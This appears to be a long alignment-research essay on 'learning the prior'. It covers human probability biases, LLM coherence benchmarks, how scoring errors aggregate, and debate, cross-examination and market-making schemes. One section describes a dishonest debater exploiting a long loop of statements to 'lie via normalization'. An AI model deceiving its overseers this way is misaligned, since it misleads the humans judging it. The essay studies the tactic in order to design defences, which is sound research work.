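*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post by a long-standing sceptic of amplification, gives the example of a plan to try "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A model that imitates a person can't evaluate this plan, because the person doesn't know what the words mean. If z contained the phrase, a pointer could take a copy to its definition, but the definition might depend on several more unfamiliar terms, and those on others. A commenter replied that a real concept must have developed from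 other concepts, which are hopefully easier to understand, and that the judge should reject anything no one can explain. That would keep nonsense out of z, but it would also exclude true discoveries that take a person years to learn, and a competitive z may need some of those.

The post argues that systems built by amplification would never become very powerful, citing Yudkowsky's arguments among its reasons. The same commenter thought those arguments might prove too much, since GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI language model, had probably solved an open mathematical problem. But that was one trained model that could read the whole problem, so the result doesn't show that many copies could do the same with a small piece each.

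Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break up cognitive work, and he hoped to settle the matter by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. To test this for the prior score, developers could take a text short enough for a few people to read in full and plant contradictions between distant passages. They could then compare those people's scores with the total from copies that each see one statement and limited context.

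## How accurately people and models score single pieces

However developers divide a library, each copy of the predictor has to score a piece of it. The copy's score may differ from the one a person would have given. People can measure that error with spot checks, and more training should reduce it. But people's own scores may not follow the rules of probability, and more training doesn't help with that, because a predictor that imitates people well also imitates their mistakes.

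### Details that make a claim seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, that two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. Participants were asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. Most chose the second option. They concluded that people were judging how well each option fits the description of Linda, and the second fits it better.

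They then tried other wordings, other subjects and better-trained participants.

| Problem | Participants | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, choosing the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda, choosing which statement to bet on | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Linda, rating each statement | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |
| An unlikely symptom, alone or with a typical one | 103 hospital doctors | 91% on average |
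| A man has had a heart attack, or has had one and is over 55 | 115 undergraduates | 58% |
| The same, but a different man is over 55 | 90 undergraduates | 29% |

The doctors made the error despite their medical knowledge. Training in statistics helped, and so did removing the link between the two claims (last row).

The experiment closest to scoring a hypothesis text was run at a 1982 forecasting congress with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. As log scores these are −6.6 and −5.4, so the extra claim raised the score by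 1.2 nats, although adding a claim cannot make a hypothesis more probable. If people judged whole libraries this way, a library would score higher if it added plausible causes and vivid consequences to its claims.

Adding up conditional scores prevents part of this error. Each term is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be above zero, and a statement added at the end of the text can't raise the total however badly someone judges it. A statement added earlier still can, because it changes the question that later judges answer. Suppose a judge gives the invasion a probability of 1 per cent and the suspension, given the invasion, 30 per cent. Together they get 0.3 per cent, which is still more than the forecasters gave the suspension alone. Putting causes before effects makes conditional scores easier to judge, but it is also the order that makes this error most likely. Tversky and Kahneman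 note that people find it more natural to judge an effect given its cause than to judge both together, which favours the chain rule. They also cite their earlier work, in which a strong causal link biased those conditional judgements.

Conjunction errors can also occur inside a piece. "Huskies have thick coats because people bred them to pull sleds in the Arctic" contains at least three claims, and the explanation may make the sentence seem more likely than the bare claim about coats. Developers can reduce this risk by using smaller pieces, but they then have more scores to add up.

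Critics have argued that the participants misunderstood the question. Someone who sees both statements might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. That can't explain the forecasts, because each group saw only one statement, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. In the medical study, 60 of 62 doctors confirmed that they had not assumed a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one. Ralph Hertwig questioned whether people read "and" as the logical "and". Feldman and co-authors tested this in a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants. They found the conjunction effect for Linda and no support for ambiguous wording as the cause. But they found no effect for a second character, James, so the size of the error seems to depend heavily on the description.

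Tversky and Kahneman conclude that no formula can calculate people's judgement of a conjunction from their separate judgements of its parts, because the judgement also depends on how well the parts fit together. So if the human prior means whatever people would say about the whole text, even perfect scores for separate pieces won't determine it. A better target for the scheme is what people would say after noticing their mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 doctors their own conjunction errors, the doctors didn't defend them, and most seemed dismayed. Undergraduates were harder to persuade. Of 58 who read an argument for each answer to the Linda problem, 65 per cent preferred the argument from resemblance. One participant who accepted the rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Developers who ask people how plausible a passage seems may also get an opinion rather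 than a judgement of probability.

### Alternatives that nobody mentions

A claim's probability depends on what else might be true, and people tend to neglect possibilities that nobody has named. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "An accident" usually seems less likely than "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident". Spelling out the alternatives to an event also makes the event itself seem less likely.

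Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 52 experts in Tel Aviv the case of a man who had just had a heart attack, and each expert estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
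| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of the outcomes must happen, but the doctors' probabilities for them add up to 164 per cent. If every estimate was too high by the same factor, each log score was too high by 0.49 nats. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about, even though the doctors knew that colleagues were judging the others.

*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) explains that when people judge one possibility, they lump the others together, and the group seems less likely than its members would separately. A copy that scores a single piece is in a similar position. Suppose one candidate text says huskies shed mostly in spring, and others say summer, autumn or winter. Judges who each see only one of these claims may overrate all four. If they overrate all four equally, the comparison between these texts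 is still fair, but each text gains an advantage over one that doesn't specify a season.

The problem does not arise in the same way when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay and another group for the probability that he would die during it. The average answers were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99. Asking for the probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false should therefore give two numbers that sum to about one. Both numbers could still be inaccurate, because the judge may overlook many of the specific ways the statement could be false.

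Naming the alternatives changes the scores a good deal. In another of their experiments, 59 junior doctors considered a woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw only two possible diagnoses and "none of the above" gave gastroenteritis an average probability of 31 per cent. Those who saw three more diagnoses gave it 16 per cent, a difference of 0.66 nats. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities and compare them at similar levels of detail.

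That is sensible advice for scoring z, but the experiment doesn't show that the longer list made the estimates more accurate. The patient was fictional, so there was no correct probability to compare the estimates with. The longer list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked, or it may have drawn too much attention to the diseases it named. Developers would need to test scoring on pieces with known answers to find out which.

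They also can't always solve the problem by giving each alternative a fixed amount of support and dividing by the total. That method assumes that the support for one alternative doesn't depend on which other it is compared with. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* reports that people's estimates of how likely a cyclist was to win a simulated race systematically violated this assumption. A score for "huskies shed in spring" may therefore depend on which other seasons the judge sees beside it, so the judge should see the same list for every candidate text.

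### What language models get right and wrong

Language models used to have many of the same faults as people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time often broke the rules of probability in similar ways. When they asked a model for the same probability repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of moderate probability, as people's do.

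Recent models do much better on simple conjunctions. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes 50 test items on the conjunction rule. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5 per cent of the time and Mistral Large 10 per cent. Error rates were slightly higher in some other languages, and Haiku's was 15 per cent in Chinese. The items differ from those Tversky and Kahneman used, so we can't compare these percentages directly with those for people. The conjunction rule is also famous, so a model may have learned to recognize the standard test.

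The same models did poorly on a less familiar requirement. As a cause gets stronger, the probability of its effect should keep moving in the same direction. In English, all five models reversed direction in 28 to 33 per cent of cases. For example, a model might give shedding a higher probability for a fairly heavy coat than for a light one, but a lower probability for a very heavy coat than for a fairly heavy one. Claude Opus 4.6 made no conjunction errors but reversed direction in 29 per cent of cases.

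Another test uses the law of total probability, which requires a claim's probability to equal its average over the possible cases. With the labellers' figures for sled dogs, the probability of thick coats must be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6, so a copy that gave 0.7 when asked directly would contradict its other answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law, using facts that the models had to infer from context. The best model was about 4.5 times as coherent as the worst. The persistent inconsistencies were specific to particular items and unrelated to how long a model reasoned, so developers can't expect to remove them by subtracting a constant or giving each copy more time. But they were also a sign that the model was wrong about the facts, so they could help developers choose which pieces to send to a person.

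Conditional scores matter most for the chain rule, and the evidence about them is discouraging. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each statement separate probabilities of being true, false or neither, and checks how they change when the model takes on new information. A coherent change has to satisfy four inequalities, and no model managed this more than 0.206 per cent of the time in any subject. Missing one inequality by a tiny amount counts as a failure, so the result shows that exact coherence almost never happens but shows little about the size of the errors.

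A judge can be coherent without being calibrated. It is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 0.9 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is hard to check for very unlikely claims, which are the most important ones for the prior to penalize. To check whether claims scored at one in a million are true about that often, we would need several million such claims with known answers.

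In learning the prior, a model trained to predict human plausibility judgements has to learn people's conjunction errors, even if the underlying model obeys the conjunction rule. Developers could instead train it on judgements from people who have seen their inconsistencies and corrected them. This would give it a better target but take much more of each person's time.

### How small errors add up

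If a text has a million statements and every copy scores its statement 0.01 nats too high, the total is 10,000 nats too high. An error of 0.01 nats is the difference between a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.909, which no person would notice.

Independent errors do less damage because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If a million scores have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 × √1,000,000, or 100 nats. Each error is typically about ten times as large as the shared bias, but together they typically cause only about a hundredth as much error in the total.

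Errors don't have to be identical to behave like a shared bias. If N scores have errors with standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then

standard deviation of the total = σ √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

With σ at 0.1 and a million statements, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 100 nats to about 10,000.

| Error in each of a million scores | Effect on the total, in nats |
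|---|---|
| The same bias of 0.01 nats | 10,000 |
| Independent errors, standard deviation 0.1 | about 100 either way |
| The same, but with a correlation of 0.01 | about 10,000 either way |
| Probabilities correct on average, each off by about 10 per cent | about 5,000 too low |

The figure in the last row arises because a probability that is 10 per cent too low reduces the logarithm slightly more than one that is 10 per cent too high increases it. The average log score is therefore about 0.1²/2, or 0.005 nats, too low, even if the probabilities are correct on average. Developers can reduce this effect by having 100 copies score each statement and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. If the copies' errors were independent, the loss over the whole text would fall from 5,000 nats to about 50.

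Averaging can't remove a bias that all the copies share, and they probably share some because they have the same weights and learned from the same human judgements. If the predictor scores confident sentences slightly too high, every copy does. Random sampling and different contexts make the copies' scores vary without removing this bias. Using models from several developers might help, though not with mistakes that come from the human judgements.

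People share biases too. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes kill. The answers were highly consistent, but they systematically overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. If people judge background claims the same way, the prior will give absurd claims too much probability and ordinary ones too little. Suppose a judge gives the snow rule a probability of one in ten thousand when it deserves one in a million, and gives each ordinary fact 0.99 when it deserves 0.999. The snow rule's log-probability is then 4.6 nats too high and each ordinary fact's is 0.009 nats too low, so it takes about 500 ordinary facts to offset the error on the snow rule.

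These totals overstate the problem, because the search only compares texts. If two candidates each have a million statements with the same 0.01-nat bias, the extra 10,000 nats cancel. But if one candidate has 1,000 more statements than the other, it gains 10 nats, which is more than the wolf rule's 6.9-nat lead over the snow rule. Since each extra statement raises the score slightly, the search may favor texts that split claims into smaller ones.

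Noise also partly cancels. Suppose two candidates differ in 1,000 statements and share the rest. If developers reuse the scores of the shared statements, only 2,000 independent errors remain, and their combined standard deviation is 4.5 nats. That is far less than 100 nats, but still large compared with a difference of 6.9 nats. Developers can reuse scores only if the changed statements don't affect the conditional scores of the shared ones.

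### Testing the scores on short texts

Developers could look for a shared bias by using texts that people can read in full. They could write 500 texts of 20 unrelated statements each, ask people how likely each whole text is to be true, and compare the answers with the summed scores that separate copies give the statements. If the sums averaged 0.2 nats too high, that would suggest a bias of 0.01 nats per statement, which the developers could subtract.

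Such a correction has limited precision. With 10,000 statements in all and independent errors of 0.1 nats, the estimated bias has a standard error of 0.001 nats, even if people judge the whole texts perfectly. When two candidates differ in length by 1,000 statements, the resulting uncertainty is about one nat, which is small enough to separate the wolf rule from the snow rule. For the full prior score of a million statements, the uncertainty is about 1,000 nats. To reduce it to one nat, people would have to judge ten billion statements, ten thousand times as many as the text contains.

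A gap between the sum of the separate scores and the judgement of the whole could also have several causes. Using unrelated statements rules out one of them, which is that separate scores ignore connections between pieces. If the gap grew in proportion to the number of statements, the likely cause would be a constant bias in scoring each one. If it appeared mainly in texts about medicine or texts with long sentences, developers would need different corrections for different pieces.

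But people may be wrong about the whole, as the forecasters were. Recalibrating the copies to match such judgements would teach the copies the conjunction error. Developers could reduce the risk by showing people the separate scores, pointing out any violation of the rule, and letting them revise both those scores and their judgement of the whole. Checking many answers for consistency takes more work, but a few people could do it by hand for a text of 20 statements.

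Even a successful recalibration would apply only to statements like those in the short texts, so developers would have to keep adding passages from the search's current candidates to the test.

### Whether human priors are good enough

In the discussion under Barnes's post, a commenter objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Irving also thought it would be hard to get calibrated estimates from people for even one statement. But he noted that ordinary debates about probabilities already have this difficulty, and that learning the prior would be worse off only if it relied more on the probabilities being consistent with each other. It does seem to rely on this more. A debate can reach the right verdict when its judge is roughly right about one disputed claim, but a prior score is the sum of a million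 judgements, including the bias in each.

Barnes agreed that people are not great at assigning priors. Her main reply was that nobody has a way to get better priors than the best prior of an amplified human, meaning a person helped by many copies of a model. She argued that this prior is, in theory, at least as good as a neural network's built-in prior, because the amplified human could adopt the network's prior if they decided it was better than their own.

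She also disagreed about science. In her view, scientists mostly collect more data and measure how well theories predict that data. They still need a prior, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data and scientists prefer the simple and elegant ones.

Barnes is right that collecting data doesn't remove the need for a prior. But new experiments can correct a scientist's poor prior, while learning the prior is meant for questions where that correction isn't available.

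Her main reply holds for an ideal amplified human who can recognize a better prior. That ability depends on the same kind of judgement that the commenter doubts. Someone who prefers vivid explanations to bare claims may also prefer a prior that rewards vividness. The number in the objective would also be the sum of a million quick scores from copies of one predictor, rather than this person's considered judgement of the library. That sum could be a poor estimate of the amplified human's prior even if no better prior exists.

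Poor priors may be good enough for short texts. The labellers thought the wolf rule a thousand times as plausible as the snow rule, so their judgement of either could be wrong by a factor of several hundred without changing the order. In a hypothesis the size of a library, errors of less than 0.001 per cent in each score can combine into an error that large.

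## Checking that separately given scores are consistent with each other

Scores can be checked for whether they obey the rules of probability together, even though nobody can look up how plausible a passage really is. Suppose one copy of the predictor gives 0.6 to "Huskies shed most in spring" and another gives 0.7 to "Huskies shed most in autumn". Each score looks reasonable alone, but only one of the claims can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. These add up to 1.3, so at least one of the scores is too high.

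These scores break normalization, the requirement that the probabilities of all mutually exclusive alternatives sum to one. The heart specialists broke it too, but anyone who saw their averages for all four outcomes could spot the mistake. That check is not possible when there are too many alternatives for anyone to see them all.

### A loop too long for one debate

Irving's example in *Learning the smooth prior* is an extremely long closed loop of statements, each slightly different from the last, as in the line from huskies to tomatoes. A debate can cover only part of the loop, so a dishonest debater can claim that this part is highly probable, then make the same claim about another part in the next debate. Irving calls this strategy "lie via normalization".

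He doesn't say which probabilities have to sum to one. The probabilities of paraphrases don't have to, because paraphrases can all be true together, so this version of the argument needs a loop of mutually exclusive alternatives.

Suppose the year is divided into 1,000 equal periods of just under nine hours, and husky shedding peaks in exactly one of them. The average probability of a period must then be 0.001. A debater who gives each period 0.003 assigns a total of only 6 per cent to the twenty periods that fit into one debate, which sounds modest. But if the debater does this in all fifty debates that cover the year, the probabilities add up to 3, and each period's score is 1.1 nats too high.

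Comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Suppose copies compare each period with the one before and always judge it 0.1 per cent more probable. Nobody could object to any one of these judgements. But a full trip around the ring multiplies the probability by 1.001 a thousand times, or by 2.7, so the first period is 2.7 times as probable as itself. In logarithms, the steps around any loop must cancel:

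Σ log [P(next) / P(current)] = 0.

Here each step is 0.001 nats and the sum is 1 nat. This rule applies to paraphrases as well as alternatives. The rule matters because Christiano suggested asking people for the ratio of two candidates' priors, and ratios like these don't correspond to any prior.

### Estimating the total by sampling

When Irving began his notes, he thought the best version of learning the prior might be debate with cross-examination. In cross-examination, a debater questions several copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other, and quotes any contradictions between their answers. The loop made him doubt this. He concluded that a working scheme would have to add an estimate of the normalization constant, which is the sum of the unadjusted probabilities.

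The scheme would sample probabilities around the loop to estimate its overall shape. If the network's arguments consistently supported probabilities that were too high, training would lower them. Irving thinks this is compatible with a network that produces statements only on request, even if the loop is exponentially long.

In the shedding example, developers could ask about 50 periods chosen at random. If the answers average 0.003, the estimated total is 1,000 × 0.003, or 3. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, the standard error of this total is only about 0.14. The developers could then divide every probability by 3.

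But this works only because the probabilities are similar. Suppose a predictor correctly gives 0.9 to one period and 0.0001 to each of the others. A sample of 50 misses the likely period 95 per cent of the time, and the estimated total is then 0.1. Developers who trusted that estimate would raise every score tenfold, making correct scores wrong. On an exponentially long loop, almost every random sample would miss the likely period, so choosing a useful sample requires knowing roughly where the probable statements are.

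The choice of sample matters for comparisons too. If each comparison has a random error of 0.1 nats, developers need about 40,000 comparisons of neighbouring periods to distinguish an average step of 0.001 nats from zero. They need far fewer if they compare periods on opposite sides of the ring. The steps from January to July imply that the July period is 1.65 times as probable as the January one, while the steps from July back to January imply the opposite. A judge who compares the two periods directly must disagree with at least one of these results.

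Irving doesn't say how to choose the samples, how to find the loops, or which probabilities to lower when a total is too high. He expects the details to depend on the protocol, which might rely on the n-way assumption or on something else.

### Answers given in separate conversations

Irving takes a more realistic case from the economist Tyler Cowen. Supply is elastic if a small rise in price brings a large rise in output, and inelastic if output hardly changes. In the blog post *Consistency about elasticities* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), Cowen argues that people who think economic stimulus works must believe that supply is elastic, since higher demand has to increase output. He also argues that people who want a higher minimum wage must believe that supply is inelastic, since otherwise more expensive labour would reduce output and employment.

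Suppose a model recommends stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another. If asked about supply, it tells the first person that supply is elastic and the second that it is inelastic. Neither conversation contains a contradiction. But if both policies came up in one debate, an opponent could go back to the point where the two arguments split and ask about supply there. Irving's intuition is that learning the prior would add a mechanism for detecting such conflicts across possible conversations.

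He admits that he doesn't know enough economics to say whether Cowen is right, and the premises are debatable. In a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *But not all those elasticities are the same…* (2021), Cowen concedes that the elasticities are not identical. He describes the popular combination as inelastic long-run demand for labour and elastic short-run industry supply. A reader of Econlib's *supply and aggregate supply are unrelated concepts* (2021) found it entirely consistent to believe that employment responds strongly to total demand and weakly to the minimum wage.

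So a check that leaves out the model's probability for the premises could penalize a consistent view. Suppose a model gives each policy a probability of 0.8 of being a good idea. If Cowen's premises are certain, at most one of the policies can be a good idea, so a total of 1.6 is incoherent. But if the premises hold only with probability r, both policies can be good ideas when the premises fail, and the limit on the total rises from 1 to 2 − r. The model's answers are then coherent as long as it gives the premises a probability of 0.4 or less.

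### Letting a debater quote other conversations

In his comments on Irving's notes, Hubinger proposes "cross-examination of the zeroth debater" as a remedy. The zeroth debater is the debating model before it has seen the current question. An opponent may ask it about anything else and quote the answer. If the model is defending a higher minimum wage, the opponent can show that it would have recommended stimulus and justified this by saying that supply is elastic. Ordinary cross-examination finds contradictions only within one debate, whereas this version can also find contradictions with what the model would say in any other debate.

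In the shedding example, the opponent could avoid quoting 1,000 scores by asking the model for the probability that shedding peaks in the first half of the year, then in each quarter, continuing through about ten levels to single periods. If the model gives the whole year a probability of 1 and its scores for single periods add up to 3, then at some level the scores for the two halves of a block must add up to at least 11 per cent more than the score for the block itself. The opponent can show the judge just those three numbers, such as 0.2 for the block and 0.112 for each half. The judge doesn't need to know when huskies shed, because the numbers all come from the model and addition shows that they conflict.

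### One market for every question

Hubinger notes that his remedy brings debate closer to market making, which he had proposed earlier in *AI safety via market making*. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The first model predicts how probable a person will think "yes" is at the end of the procedure.
2. The second model writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
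3. The first model sees the argument and predicts again, and the two steps repeat until its predictions stop changing.
4. Developers keep the first model and discard the second.

The first model is like a market maker who posts a price, and the second is like a trader who profits from information that moves it. A stable price suggests that no remaining argument would change the person's mind.

The trader may also quote the market's prices on other questions. Suppose the market prices the minimum-wage claim at 0.8. The trader can point out that the market also prices stimulus at 0.8 and explain why the two conflict. If the person's estimate then falls to 0.4, the market maker has predicted badly, and training pushes it towards consistent prices. Hubinger suggests that the market is in effect a z, and that the procedure works to keep it globally consistent.

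Hubinger also notes that market making cannot correct an inconsistency spread so widely that nobody can show it to a human. The method assumes that every argument, however large, has a summary short enough for a person to read, which he compares to the n-way assumption. The shedding example meets this condition because questions about halves and quarters provide short summaries. A thousand rules that conflict only at the end of a long derivation may have no such summary.

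Shah raised another problem in a discussion of the proposal. A trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the market's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that answer by quoting the first. The two answers are consistent but both wrong. If the equations were much longer, a person might be able to check that one follows from the other but not whether either is true. Hubinger replied that, at least in theory, people can avoid such circular arguments for any computable claim by relying only on smaller claims. Shah doubted that they could do this in practice, though he found it plausible that some other argument would always break the circle. The smaller claim is usually obvious in arithmetic, but it is much less obvious whether a claim about husky coats should rest on one about climate or the other way round.

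### Tests on language models that forecast

The closest experiments concern models that forecast events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models logically related questions separately and checked the answers against ten rules. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, and counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite give a profit of about 0.01. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed.

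| Rule | Failures on questions from forecasting sites | Failures on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
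| P(A or B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| The chain rule for three events | 30% | 54% |
| P(A) equals its average over whether B happens | 47% | 45% |

A prior score relies on the chain rule, which o1-mini often violated with only three events. The threshold is also loose, since the block with a probability of 0.2 and halves of 0.112 each would give a profit of only about 0.0008. A model could therefore give probabilities that add up to 3 and still pass every check of a block against its two halves, if it gave each half of the year 0.5 and spread the excess evenly over the nine levels below.

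In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) avoid this weakness by testing a whole set of answers at once. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session. They calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. If the answers are adjusted to be coherent while keeping the largest change to any one of them as small as possible, that change equals this profit. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined.

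The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even errors of 0.002 matter in a library, because a million of them in the same direction would add up to thousands of nats.

Further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B are relevant to how developers should question copies of a predictor. The answers were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, when the model was told which forecasting procedure to follow, and when the prompt included an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Averaging five runs helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical in every run. Asking about all 14 events in one session removed nearly all the incoherence. That is encouraging for small groups of related claims, but developers can't put a library of claims into one question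 and expect a considered answer to each.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that answers that pass the full test cannot fail any other test of coherence applied to the same answers. But the full test has a similar limit, because the calculation has to consider every possible combination of truth values. Four ranges of return give only four cases, but each additional independent statement doubles the number. Someone also has to know how the statements are related. For stock returns, the relationships follow from the definitions, but for a library, finding them is most of the work.

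### Whether enforcing consistency makes scores more accurate

More consistent models tend to be better forecasters. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and forecasting error across their models. But making a given model consistent won't necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's answers with the consistent probabilities that their trader would have bet on. This reduced violations of the rules they enforced, but didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve the forecasts.

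*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how correcting an inconsistency can make a forecast better or worse. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent, but the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. The smallest correction sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

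Yuan and colleagues started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Normalization requires the probabilities to sum to 1 when a set of questions covers every possible outcome exactly once, but the sum was typically off by nearly 0.5. They then trained a smaller model to revise related forecasts after reading them together, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each. The table compares this method with others. Forecasting error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

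| Method | Change in forecasting error | Change in violations of sums to one |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The trained model's forecasts were the most accurate even though some inconsistency remained, while the untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but worse than the originals. Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent, so most of the benefit came from comparing the reasons for conflicting forecasts rather than from adjusting the numbers. This suggests that copies scoring a hypothesis text should record why they gave each score, so that a later copy can decide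 which of two conflicting scores to change.

The result may not transfer easily, because Yuan and colleagues trained partly on how real events turned out, and no event can show how plausible a claim should have seemed beforehand. Developers would need carefully considered human judgements instead. The trained model also handled only small groups of questions whose relationships Yuan and colleagues had specified in advance.

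Another risk is that training on a fixed list of checks may teach a model to pass those checks and nothing more. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything satisfies several of their rules. They suggest training against an adversary that looks for questions the model will answer inconsistently, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training method along these lines. That would make inconsistencies easier to find, but it couldn't detect a model whose answers are wrong but consistent with each other.

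Consistent scores can still be wrong. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. Suppose a predictor gave the wolf rule the labellers' probability for the snow rule, and vice versa, and adjusted all its related answers to match. Its scores would pass every consistency check, yet they would favour the snow rule by 6.9 nats. Only comparing its scores with what people find plausible would expose the mistake.

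## Using the summed score to search for the best hypothesis

The search doesn't need to know how plausible a library is. It only needs to know which of two candidates is better, so an error matters only if it reverses that choice. Given a current text z and a proposed replacement z′, the search should switch if

log [P(z′) / P(z)] + Σ log [P(y | x, z′) / P(y | x, z)] > 0,

where the sum runs over the questions in D. A bias that raises both prior scores equally cancels, so only the error in the difference between them matters. How large an error the search can tolerate depends on how close the contest is.

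### Judging a change instead of a text

Christiano suggested asking people for the ratio of two priors, and Barnes suggested asking whether a change to z makes it better or worse. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes how to train on such answers. Labellers pick the more plausible of two candidate texts, and the model of the prior learns to give higher scores to the texts they pick.

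These choices show which of two texts people find more plausible, but not necessarily by how much. In the usual form of this training, the difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeller picks one text over the other. If every labeller picks the wolf rule, training keeps pushing the scores apart, whether people find that rule twice as plausible as the snow rule or a thousand times as plausible. In the second case, the difference matches the log ratio of the priors only if labellers pick the snow rule about one time in a thousand.

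The search needs the size of the change in the log prior because it adds this to the change in the log-likelihood. An edit that raises the log-likelihood by 5 nats is worth making if it lowers the log prior by 2 nats, but not if it lowers it by 8. A labeller who says only that the edit makes z less plausible gives the same answer in both cases. Christiano's ratio would distinguish them, provided that people can tell a factor of about 7 (2 nats) from a factor of about 3,000 (8 nats).

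Comparing texts also saves work. Suppose an edit replaces piece zₖ with z′ₖ and leaves every other piece alone. By the chain rule, the change in the prior score is

log P(z′) − log P(z) = Σ [log P(z′ᵢ | z′₁ … z′ᵢ₋₁) − log P(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)].

Every term before k is the same for both texts, so it cancels. Term k changes because its piece has changed. The later pieces have the same wording as before, but their judges now take z′ₖ as true instead of zₖ. A later term cancels only if its judge would give the same score either way. In a Bayesian network, the only later terms that can change are those of the pieces that have zₖ as a parent, so

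log [P(z′) / P(z)] = log [P(z′ₖ | Paₖ) / P(zₖ | Paₖ)] + Σ log [P(zⱼ | Pa′ⱼ) / P(zⱼ | Paⱼ)],

where the sum runs over those pieces and Pa′ⱼ means the parents of zⱼ after the edit. If nothing else in the library depends on when huskies shed, two conditional scores are enough to compare "spring" with "autumn", even in a text of ten million passages.

By contrast, an edit to a widely used claim can change many other terms in the score. Suppose "Huskies are sled dogs" becomes "Huskies are not sled dogs". The labellers gave each sentence a probability of 0.5, so a judge who compares only those two sentences reports a tie. But the probabilities of thick coats, stamina and living in groups each fall from 0.9 to 0.3, which lowers the score by 1.1 nats per trait, or 3.3 nats in total. If the text listed fifty such traits, the score would fall by 55 nats. Editing a definition that 100,000 passages rely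 on could change 100,000 terms, and someone would have to find them all to score the edit.

Since the chain rule works in any order, we can also put the edited piece last. Then every other term cancels, and

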